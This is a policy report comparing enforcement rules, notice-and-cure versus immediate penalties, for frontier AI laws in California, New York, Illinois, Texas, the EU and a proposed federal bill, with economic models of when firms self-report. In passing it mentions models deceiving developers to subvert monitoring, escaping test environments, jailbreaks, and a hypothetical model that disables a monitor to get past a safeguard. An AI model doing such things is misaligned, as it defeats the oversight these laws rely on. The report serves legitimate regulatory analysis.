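# Notice-and-cure versus immediate enforcement for frontier AI developers

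## What is the choice between notice-and-cure and immediate enforcement?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models with more computing power than a legal threshold, usually 10^26 operations. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws regulating these companies. John Bailey compares these laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute. They mainly require a developer to have a frontier AI framework, a document that states how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models, and to report certain incidents to the government. The heaviest duties fall on companies with large revenues. Any such law must also set out what happens when a developer breaks it, and the two basic options are notice-and-cure and immediate enforcement.

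Under notice-and-cure, the authority must tell a firm of an alleged violation and give it a set time, called the cure period, to fix it before seeking a penalty. Texas's general AI law, which deals with harmful uses of AI rather than frontier safety as such, is a clear example. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) bars the state attorney general from suing until 60 days after giving written notice. It bars the suit altogether if the company fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat.

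Under immediate enforcement, the authority may seek a penalty as soon as a violation has occurred, and the company has no right to end the case by fixing the fault. California chose this for its frontier AI law, SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the act, shows that the attorney general may sue for civil penalties and that the text contains no right to cure. Despite the name, immediate enforcement can take years, because an attorney general still has to investigate, file a case and win it.

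Notice-and-cure and immediate enforcement are the ends of a range. An authority that could penalize a company at once may instead send a warning letter, which names the violation and asks for a correction but leaves the authority free to sue later. It may also drop the matter because the company cooperated. A company can plan around a right to cure but can only hope for leniency, even though a warning followed by a correction looks much like a cure to an outsider. The company decides how hard to look for faults in its models long before it knows whether the attorney general will be lenient.

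Legislators can also combine the two rules. Under the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could provisionally restrict a model that seems to pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would get notice and a chance to cure unless the danger was too close to allow it. Such an order is not a fine, but it raises the same choice. A cure right can also be temporary. The trade news site PYMNTS reported that a 2026 Colorado bill would let companies remedy violations before enforcement only until January 1, 2030.

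### Curing a fault and coming forward

A cure period differs from self-reporting credit, though both can spare a company a penalty if it corrects a violation. A cure period begins after the authority has found a violation and written to the company about it. Self-reporting credit reduces or waives the penalty for a company that reports and corrects its own violation before the authority finds it. A company that waits for the authority's notice can still use the cure period but can no longer get the credit.

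*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, describes an arrangement in which a company qualifies for reduced penalties or immunity if it discovers a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it. The company must meet all three conditions, so one that discloses a violation but does not correct it would not qualify. Some serious cases and cases of bad faith do not qualify either.

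Texas has a provision that resembles this but works differently. Besides the cure period, the statute gives a defense to a company that discovers its own violation through testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weak points. The text does not require the company to tell the attorney general to use that defense, so it gives companies a reason to look for faults but no particular reason to report them. *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025) concludes that the law makes it easy for the attorney general to investigate an alleged harm but difficult to penalize anyone for it.

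### The problem, the duty and the violation

When people argue about whether an AI company should get time to "fix the problem", they may mean a fault in a model, the legal duty to tell the government about that fault, or the violation the company commits by failing in that duty.

The fault comes first, and it need not break any law. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviors that allow someone or something to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. It defines an incident as a real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as incidents, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. A reporting law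 has to pick a definition, and that choice determines which faults the government hears about.

A developer's duty to report depends on how the statute defines a reportable incident. California requires reports of a "critical safety incident", and most categories of incident involve actual death, injury or other harm. Amendments narrowed some of them to require actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. One category requires no harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer can therefore find an alarming flaw and have no duty to report it. The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty would be broader. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post by a self-described non-lawyer, interprets the bill as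 making every escape from a test environment reportable, even if nobody is harmed, and raises concerns about the effect on laboratories whose test environments leak.

A violation is something the company does or fails to do, not something the model does. A developer that removes a danger by repairing its model within hours is still in violation if it never files the report the law requires. If it files on time but leaves the model as it was, it has met the reporting duty, though the danger remains. Because a right to cure applies to violations, a developer that missed a deadline might cure by filing late, even if the model is no safer. Some violations do concern the safety work itself, and curing those would take more than paperwork. In California, for example, a large developer also faces a penalty if it fails to follow its own frontier AI framework.

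### Devices that act at other moments

Arguments about AI often compare notice-and-cure with several older legal devices that also protect firms from penalties. These devices apply at different times, so each affects a different decision.

Fair notice is the legal principle that the state may not punish anyone under a rule whose meaning they could not reasonably have known. It concerns how clear the law was before the conduct, although a firm normally raises it afterwards, as a defense. "Notice" here means notice of what the rule requires, whereas in notice-and-cure it means notice that the authority believes the firm has broken the rule.

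A no-action letter is a statement by an agency or its staff that it does not intend to act against conduct that a firm has described. A firm typically asks for one before it goes ahead, while it can still change its plans. The letter covers only the conduct described.

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a product for a limited time under an authority's supervision, and during the test the authority waives some rules or suspends penalties. How much this protects the firm depends on what the authority has waived. Ferraro and Saber call the Texas sandbox a "shallow safe harbor" because participants remain subject to the law's core prohibitions.

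A safe harbor is a provision that shields a firm from liability if the firm met stated conditions before anyone brought a case. Credit for self-reporting can be a safe harbor if a statute promises full immunity in advance. In AI policy, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also uses the term for the protection of independent researchers who test a company's models, which it distinguishes from any protection for the developer.

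### Why early reports matter

An attorney general can't discover that a model switched off a monitor during a test run the way a health inspector can find a dirty kitchen, by walking in. The developer may be the only one able to report such a fault. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law as trusting developers, who hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify what they can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test for and monitor emerging risks.

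Faults also recur from one company to the next. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, worked on many models besides the one first attacked. A report from one developer could thus warn the others, but only if somebody passes it on, and Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of flaw reports do not do this by default. California's act lets officials send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Rival developers are not on that list, and the public gets an anonymized summary once a year. For warning other developers, how reports are shared may matter as much as the penalty for failing to submit them.

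Timing matters because warnings often come without injuries. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow the same pattern. If they do, a government that hears only about injuries will miss most of the incidents it could learn from. As *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out, reporting does not remove a hazard in advance. It does limit further harm and expose weak controls, which is more useful before the same fault appears elsewhere.

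The evidence does not settle which enforcement rule is better. Wei and Heim argue that learning from incidents and holding companies to account often require opposite designs, since a company that expects a fine has reason not to volunteer information. This favors leniency, and a legal duty to report does not remove the problem. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting, for example of adverse reactions to vaccines. But Wei and Heim also cite a 2023 study by Kesari on mandatory reports of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general, which found that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average, possibly because firms dropped unsafe practices once they had to answer for them. Accountability may therefore make companies somewhat more careful, even where it makes them less willing to disclose problems.

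### A developer on day 0

In a hypothetical case, a large frontier developer is running routine internal tests on a new version of a model, and customers already use the previous version. The tests are not meant to provoke misbehavior, but an engineer reading the logs sees that the model got around a safeguard by disabling a monitor that should have stopped it. No one has been harmed, and no one outside the company knows. The engineer cannot tell whether this was a fluke or whether the version customers are using would do the same.

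On day 0, the developer can investigate, fix the model, report to the authority or stay silent, and it can combine these. The tempting combination is to fix the model and stay silent. Investigating carries legal risk, because it produces records and may turn a vague suspicion into a discovery that starts a reporting deadline. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, reports that in cyber insurance, parties worried about liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The paper predicts the same for AI, though its evidence comes from cyber insurance.

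Notice-and-cure gives a developer good reason to investigate possible problems but only weak reason to report them, even when the law requires a report. If the developer stays silent and the authority never finds out, nothing happens. If the authority does find out, perhaps from an employee, it sends a notice. The developer then files the missing report, makes whatever changes the cure requires and shows that it has done so, and the matter ends with little consequence beyond embarrassment and no penalty. Investigating is also less frightening under this rule, because the developer can still cure much of what it might find.

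Under immediate enforcement, a developer that has not reported can be penalized as soon as the deadline passes, and a late report does not erase the violation. If the duty is clear, the developer has a strong reason to report on time. It need not finish its investigation first, since a law can allow a short initial report that the company amends later, as California's does. It may still hesitate because a truthful account of the disabled monitor might reveal that it had not followed its own frontier AI framework, and the authority could seek a penalty for that at once. Credit for self-reporting would reduce this second penalty without excusing companies that wait for someone else to find the fault.

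The engineer cannot say whether a disabled monitor in an internal test meets the statutory definition that triggers the duty to report, and the lawyers may argue over it for days. If it does not, the developer has no duty to report, so its silence is not a violation to cure or punish under either rule.

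## Which rule applies to frontier AI developers now?

Frontier developers in the United States face immediate enforcement. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on January 1, 2027. None of them gives a developer a right to fix a violation before the state attorney general sues. Texas gives that right, but its law has no special rules for frontier developers. In the European Union, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, as its promised year of leniency for companies that signed its code of practice ended. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also punish late incident reports without a cure period, with a penalty that would grow each day.

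| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty | Who enforces | Right to cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State attorney general | None |
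| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | In force from January 1, 2027; many duties from 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State attorney general | None |
| Texas, TRAIGA | In force | No duty to report | $12,000 if curable, $200,000 if not, $40,000 a day if continuing | State attorney general | 60 days from written notice |
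| EU AI Act | Fines possible since August 2, 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | None, though the Commission may accept commitments instead |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | $1 million per violation, each day separate | U.S. attorney general and participating state attorneys general | None for late reports |

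### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share much of their wording. California's SB 53 came first, and a client alert from the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation. New York passed its own act the same year and then amended it to resemble California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment replaced a computing-power test for large developers with California's revenue test and delayed enforcement until January 2027. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the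 governor signed this final version on March 27, 2026. Illinois followed in July with an act that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as modeled substantially on the other two. Many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

All three laws apply as soon as a company starts to train a model that meets the threshold of 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A company is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue the year before. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. Only large developers must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks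 from using their models internally.

The penalty clauses cover fewer developers than the duties do. In AGORA's archived text of SB 53, the fine applies only to "a large frontier developer", and the New York and Illinois clauses have the same limit. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would break the law by hiding a critical safety incident, but it would face no fine under these clauses.

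The reporting deadlines differ in length and in when they start. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also allows 72 hours, starting when the developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

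The deadline's starting point matters in the case of the engineer who found on day 0 that a model had disabled its monitor. In California, the company could argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident while its lawyers are still debating whether the event qualifies. That argument is weaker in New York and Illinois, where the facts in the logs may support a reasonable belief before anyone reaches a formal conclusion. But a company that never reads its logs won't learn those facts, so the shorter deadline does little to make developers look for incidents, though it pushes them to report what they have already found.

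Developers also send the reports to different agencies in each state. California's go to the Office of Emergency Services. New York's go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which must consider passing them to the attorney general. Illinois requires developers to report to both the state emergency management agency and the attorney general, the only official who can sue them. All three laws exempt the reports from public records requests. None guarantees a lower penalty to a company that reports its own violation, and none stops the attorney general from using a report as evidence of another violation.

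A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or fails to comply with its own framework. Illinois also penalizes failure to hire an outside auditor. In each state, the fine depends on the severity of the violation, up to the state's maximum. The maximums are small for these companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million, the least that could make it "large", and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. If the laws deter anyone, the accompanying lawsuit and publicity probably matter more than the fine.

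### No right to cure, and few excuses

A right to cure is usually a condition on the attorney general's power to sue, as in Texas. The New York and California acts contain no such condition. Neither do the operative sections of the engrossed Illinois bill, which predates final passage. Latham & Watkins confirms that the enacted Illinois law kept the same penalties and left enforcement to the attorney general alone.

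A minor provision in each of the New York and Illinois laws comes closest to a cure. Large developers must file a statement that identifies their owners and contacts. If the statement is missing or false, the state office can charge $1,000 for each day until the company corrects it, but only after notice and a hearing. Correcting the statement stops the charge from growing but does not cancel what has already built up, which a true cure would do.

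All three laws also contain a good-faith exception, but it applies only to the ban on false or misleading statements. It protects a company that made such a statement in good faith if the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. If a developer honestly and reasonably concluded that the disabled monitor was not a critical safety incident, and a court later disagreed, the exception would not excuse the missing report. The company would have to argue that its mistake made the violation less severe, or persuade the attorney general not to sue.

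The delayed starting dates helped unprepared companies more than either of these provisions did. By moving enforcement to January 2027, New York gave every developer time to learn the new rules without risking a fine, which is one of the purposes of a cure period. But a delay ends for everyone on the same day, while a cure period would still be available to a company that makes its first mistake in 2030.

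### When a federal standard counts instead

Developers that operate nationwide would rather file one report than four, and each state law has a clause meant to allow this. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and the state treats it as complying with the reporting section as long as it does. New York has nearly the same clause but also requires a copy of every incident report when the developer sends it to federal authorities.

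Illinois goes further, letting a developer comply with the whole act, not just the reporting section, by following a designated federal standard. But that standard must also require independent audits substantially equivalent to the state's.

These clauses leave immediate enforcement in place. In all three states, a developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates the state law. If Congress or a federal agency adopted a reporting rule with a cure period, a state attorney general could argue that missing the federal deadline was already a state violation, regardless of the cure period. The developer would reply that the cure period is part of the standard it agreed to follow. The wording does not settle this, and the question is theoretical until there is a federal standard to designate.

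### Texas

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), known as TRAIGA, took effect on the same day as SB 53 but works very differently. It bans certain harmful uses and designs, such as developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide or crime or to discriminate unlawfully. It applies to any business whose AI products Texans use, including frontier developers, but it sets no computing threshold and requires no safety framework or incident reports. The attorney general cannot collect a penalty over an undeployed system. The disabled monitor was in an unreleased version, so the law would not apply to it.

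The notice that starts the 60-day cure period must identify the specific provisions at issue. Within those 60 days, the company must also send the attorney general a written statement confirming its fix and policy changes.

A company that doesn't cure faces one of three kinds of penalty:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that the court finds curable, and the same amount for breaking the written statement
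- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that the court finds uncurable
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues

The first amount is tiny for a large company, which could promise to comply, break the promise and owe $12,000. The daily penalty gives the cure period its force. If a court counted all 60 days, a violation that continued throughout could add between $120,000 and $2.4 million. The upper figure is more than twice California's maximum for a single violation. The attorney general must also wait 60 days when a violation can't be cured, even though the company can't use that time to avoid a suit.

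TRAIGA's defense for violations that a company discovers itself is broader than the cure right. It covers violations found through testing, through feedback from people who believe a violation has occurred, or by following state agency guidelines. It also covers violations found through an internal review if the company substantially complies with a recognized risk management framework, such as the one the National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes for generative AI. The company doesn't have to wait for a notice or meet a deadline. Read literally, the defense doesn't require the company to fix what it found, although a court might well refuse to protect a company that let the violation continue.

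How often the Texas defense will matter is unclear. Most of the bans on private companies require intent, which red-teaming is poorly suited to uncover because it tests what a model does. If testers find that a model encourages self-harm and nobody at the company intended that, there may be no violation to defend against. The Texas defense is a useful example of how to reward companies for looking for problems, but it is weak evidence of how such a reward would work under a frontier law, where a company can break a rule without intending to.

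### The European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) regulates developers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. It places the strictest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires these developers to keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, along with possible corrective measures. An incident is serious if it leads to certain kinds of actual harm, such as death, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

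The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Signatories send a first report within 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harms. California has a single deadline of 15 days, the same as the longest in the code.

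The maximum fines under the EU AI Act are much larger than those in the American states. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with €10 billion in turnover could owe up to €300 million.

The act contains no right to cure, but the Commission has several ways to let a company correct a problem. Before fining a company, it must communicate its preliminary findings and hear the company's answer. Under Article 93, it may open a "structured dialogue" with a developer before ordering measures. If the developer then offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The result for the developer might be much like that of a successful cure in Texas, but the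 developer cannot insist on it because the Commission decides whether the commitments are good enough.

The EU also gave all developers a year without fines. The duties for new general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the power to fine began on August 2, 2026. When the code of practice appeared in July 2025, the Commission announced that during this first year the AI Office would not treat signatories as in breach if they had not yet fully carried out their commitments. It would assume good faith and work with them toward full compliance. From August 2, 2026, signatories face fines like other developers, though the Commission must take their commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

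### The FRONTIER Act

A bipartisan group in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. California's act does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a federal statute could replace both the state's duties for developers and its rule on enforcing them.

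The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred. Its broader definition of an incident includes theft of model weights even if nobody is injured. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continued would count as a separate violation. The U.S. attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports. A state attorney general would normally have to notify federal officials in writing before filing, but would not have to notify the company.

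The reporting section has no cure period, unlike the bill's procedure for emergency orders.

The federal bill's daily penalty would change what a company does after it misses a deadline. California's act doesn't count each day separately, so the maximum fine for one missing report is arguably $1 million whether the report is one day late or a hundred. Once the deadline has passed, the company gains little by filing, and filing proves the violation. Under the federal bill, the penalty could be up to $10 million for a report ten days late, and up to another $1 million for each further day. A company that notices its mistake on the second day has a strong reason to file quickly, but one that notices after six months faces a possible penalty of about $180 million if it comes forward, and may decide to stay silent and risk being caught. The bill's reporting section gives no credit for self-reporting.

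The act is numbered H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It had not reached the House floor as of September 17, when Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that no AI bill had done so.

### The White House accord and a new California bill

The White House accord of September 2026 consists of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Breaking one does not by itself violate a statute, so there is no violation to cure or penalize. The state laws could still make the commitments enforceable in some cases. California can penalize a large developer that writes a commitment into its frontier AI framework and then fails to follow it. California can also penalize misleading statements, which may include a large developer's false public claims about how it manages catastrophic risk.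 Companies may therefore prefer to keep their commitments out of their frameworks.

California may soon require more than reporting and frameworks. On December 7, 2026, Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) described the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a bill from Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker. It would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories can devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limits every quarter, and the laboratories would have to submit monthly safety reports for independent verification. The same day, KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported on a legislative package that would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require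 emergency shutdown plans.

The choice of enforcement rule would matter more under a cap of this kind than it does under SB 53. If a laboratory files a monthly report late, the state still learns most of what it wanted to know. But a laboratory that exceeds its computing limit keeps whatever its models learned, even if it returns to the limit the following week. With a 60-day cure period, it could do two months of research over the limit without penalty for a first violation.

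## When does it pay a firm to report its own problem?

A developer that finds a fault in its model must decide whether to report it or stay silent. The better choice for the firm depends on the size of the fine, the chance that the authority finds out anyway, and the damage the news would do to the business. Economists have modeled this choice since the 1990s, mostly for polluters and dishonest employees, and their results apply to frontier developers with some adjustment.

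The models start from an idea that Becker (1974) applied to every kind of offense, from robbery to tax evasion, in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968. People break the law if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in some other way. For someone indifferent to risk, deterrence depends on the probability of conviction multiplied by the penalty, so a 10% chance of a $10 million fine deters as much as a 50% chance of a $2 million fine. Catching offenders is expensive and raising a fine is cheap, so Becker concluded that if offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few and fine them heavily.

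Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added the possibility that an offender comes forward. In their model, an offender reports only if the penalty for reporting is no larger than the expected penalty for staying silent, which is the penalty if caught multiplied by the chance of being caught. If silence carries a 20% chance of a $10 million fine, an offender will report only if the fine for reporting is $2 million or less.

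That comparison includes only the penalty. A developer that reports a fault may also have to repair the model, reassure customers and defend lawsuits, and no regulator can waive those costs.

### The reporting condition

Suppose a company knows of a fault and would rather not spend money on it. Let K be the cost of fixing the fault plus the commercial and legal cost of the fault becoming known. Let R be the penalty if the company reports the fault, and F the penalty if it stays silent and the authority finds out. The detection probability, p, is the chance that the authority finds out without a report.

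A company that reports pays K + R for certain. A silent company pays K + F if the authority finds out and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is p(K + F). It reports if

K + R ≤ p(K + F)

Under a cure right open to everyone, R and F are both zero, so the condition becomes K ≤ pK, which is false whenever p is below 1 and K is above zero. A company that reports is certain to pay K, while one that stays silent pays it only if the authority finds the problem.

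Immediate enforcement also gives a firm no financial reason to report if reporting earns no credit. R equals F, so the condition becomes K + F ≤ p(K + F), which is impossible when p is below 1. A larger fine makes silence even more attractive. With a 20% detection probability, each extra $1 million in fines adds $1 million to the cost of reporting but only $200,000 to the expected cost of silence.

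To get reports, the law has to charge silent companies more than it charges reporters. If it waives the penalty for reporters only, R is zero and the condition becomes

F ≥ K(1 − p)/p

With K at $10 million and p at 20%, F must be at least $40 million. The table compares several rules using the same K and p.

| Rule | R | F | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Does the company report? |
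|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure right for everyone | $0 | $0 | $10 million | $2 million | No |
| Immediate enforcement, no credit | $1 million | $1 million | $11 million | $2.2 million | No |
| Immediate enforcement, no credit, larger fine | $40 million | $40 million | $50 million | $10 million | No |
| Full credit for reporters, small fine | $0 | $1 million | $10 million | $2.2 million | No |
| Full credit for reporters, larger fine | $0 | $40 million | $10 million | $10 million | Yes, just |
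| Partial credit for reporters, very large fine | $12 million | $100 million | $22 million | $22 million | Yes, just |

In the last two rows, the costs are equal, so the company has no financial reason to prefer reporting or staying silent. Kaplow and Shavell assume that it then tells the truth, but in practice a legislator would want reporting to cost somewhat less than silence.

### When silence is a violation in itself

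The rows without credit are based on the assumption that the company owes the same penalty whether it reports or not. That is true of a violation such as ignoring its own frontier AI framework, if no law requires the company to report it. But frontier laws make it a separate violation to hide a critical safety incident. Kaplow and Shavell cite two older examples of this technique. Under the federal law on hazardous substances, a company that fails to report a release can face fines or imprisonment apart from any penalty for the release itself. Hit-and-run laws generally make it a crime for a driver not to report an accident.

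Suppose the disabled monitor from the earlier example counts as a critical safety incident but breaks no other rule. A developer that reports it on time owes nothing, so R is zero, and F is the penalty for failing to report. The arithmetic is the same as for full credit. Immediate enforcement of a clear reporting duty can therefore give developers a reason to report, if the penalty is large enough. A cure right for the same duty removes that reason because it brings F back to zero.

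A developer has less reason to report a problem if a truthful report would expose another violation. Suppose it also failed to follow its framework and would owe $1 million for that. Reporting would then cost $11 million, and the penalty for silence would have to rise from $40 million to $44 million to outweigh it. The extra $4 million is needed because the law doesn't reduce the penalty for a violation that the developer's own report reveals.

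### Caps and daily penalties

If F can't exceed $1 million, as in California, the condition holds only if the probability of detection is high. With R at zero, p must be at least K/(K + F), which is 10/11, or about 91%. An attorney general is very unlikely to have that high a chance of learning about one event in an internal test.

The same cap works much better for small problems. If fixing and revealing a fault would cost only $100,000, a detection probability of about 9% is enough to make reporting worthwhile. A low cap should therefore bring in many reports of faults that are cheap to fix and reveal, but few reports of the faults a developer most wants to hide.

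Raising the detection probability helps more than Becker's simple product would suggest. If p doubles from 20% to 40%, the penalty needed to make reporting a $10 million fault worthwhile falls by more than half, from $40 million to $15 million, because a company that is caught also bears K, the cost of the repair and the bad publicity. Where a legislature won't raise fines, protecting employees who inform the authority or giving inspectors access to test logs could have some of the same effect.

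A daily penalty strengthens the incentive to report because F grows while the company stays silent. Suppose each day after the deadline adds $1 million, the most the federal FRONTIER Act would allow, and the authority, if it finds out at all, does so on day 100. F is then $100 million, and the detection probability above which reporting on time costs less than silence falls to about 9%. At the original 20%, reporting on time costs $10 million and silence has an expected cost of $22 million, so the company reports.

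Once the deadline has passed, the same penalty discourages a late report. If the company gets no credit for reporting, a report on day 12 costs $22 million, the same as staying silent, and from day 13 silence is cheaper. The law could restore the incentive to report by waiving part of the accumulated penalty when a company reports late. It shouldn't waive all of it, or a company could wait and report only once it suspected that the authority was close to finding the problem. A court might also award less than the maximum per day, which would change all these figures.

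Kaplow and Shavell similarly argue that the reduction in penalty for confessing should be large when the police have little evidence and small once they have gathered a lot, because by then the chance of conviction is already high. A cure right does the opposite, since it offers its full benefit after the authority has found the violation, when a report would add least to what the authority knows.

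### Whether credit makes companies careless

Kaplow and Shavell show that giving companies credit for reporting their own violations need not make them less careful. The authority sets the penalty for reporters equal to what a silent violator would expect to pay, so a company deciding beforehand how careful to be faces the same expected penalty as it would without credit. They also prove that any enforcement scheme without self-reporting can be replaced by one with it that leads to the same behavior and costs less to run, because the authority doesn't have to investigate violators who have already come forward.

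In their model the discount for reporting is (1 − p) times the full penalty. Once the company also has to bear K, the discount has to be larger, and the most the law can charge a reporter is

R = pF − (1 − p)K

With F at $100 million, p at 20% and K at $10 million, the reporter's fine comes to $12 million, an 88% discount. Even with that discount, the company pays $22 million in total, the same as the expected cost of staying silent, so the prospect of credit gives it no reason to be less careful.

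A full waiver would weaken deterrence in this case. The cost of the violation would fall from $22 million to $10 million, and a company might skip a $15 million precaution that it would otherwise have taken. A full waiver makes sense when F is close to the minimum needed, $40 million in the example, because charging reporters anything would discourage them from reporting. Below that minimum, even a full waiver doesn't bring a report. If a legislature sets a low maximum penalty, the authority must therefore waive all of it to get any reports, and may still get none.

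Credit for reporting also has benefits that don't depend on the size of the discount. A company that dislikes uncertainty gains from paying a known amount instead of risking a larger penalty. The public gains if repairs happen sooner. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, points out that companies that don't report clean up only when the authority catches them. If the chance of being caught (p) is 20%, four out of five such faults would stay unrepaired. This matters a great deal for AI models, because the same fault may affect every customer every day until it is fixed.

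A developer might repair the model without reporting the fault. It would then pay for the repair whether or not it reports, so only the cost of publicity belongs in the comparison. If $6 million of the $10 million is for the repair and $4 million is for publicity, the penalty needed falls from $40 million to $16 million. The formula therefore overstates the penalty needed for companies that would have fixed the model anyway, though if those companies stay silent, the government and other developers still don't learn of the fault.

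To set the right discount, an authority needs at least a rough idea of p and K, and it rarely knows either. Kaplow and Shavell thought that the discounts offered in practice were often too small, even where the chance of punishment for silent offenders was well below 1. The saving on investigations is also limited, because the authority's threat against companies that report nothing means little unless it still checks them. Reports also cost money to process, so they may not be worth collecting for very small harms.

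### Reasons not to look

The reporting condition applies only to a company that already knows about its fault. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, studied the earlier decision whether to look for faults. In their example, the Coors Brewing Company carried out a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed the emissions, and the state health department then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known of the violations without the company's review.

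Pfaff and Sanchirico assume that a violation is easier to detect once the company has investigated, because an investigation leaves records. Some faults will cost more to fix than the harm they do, and the company will leave those unfixed. For these faults, investigating only increases the company's risk of a fine. A fine set at exactly the right level to make a company repair the faults it knows about therefore gives it too little reason to search for others.

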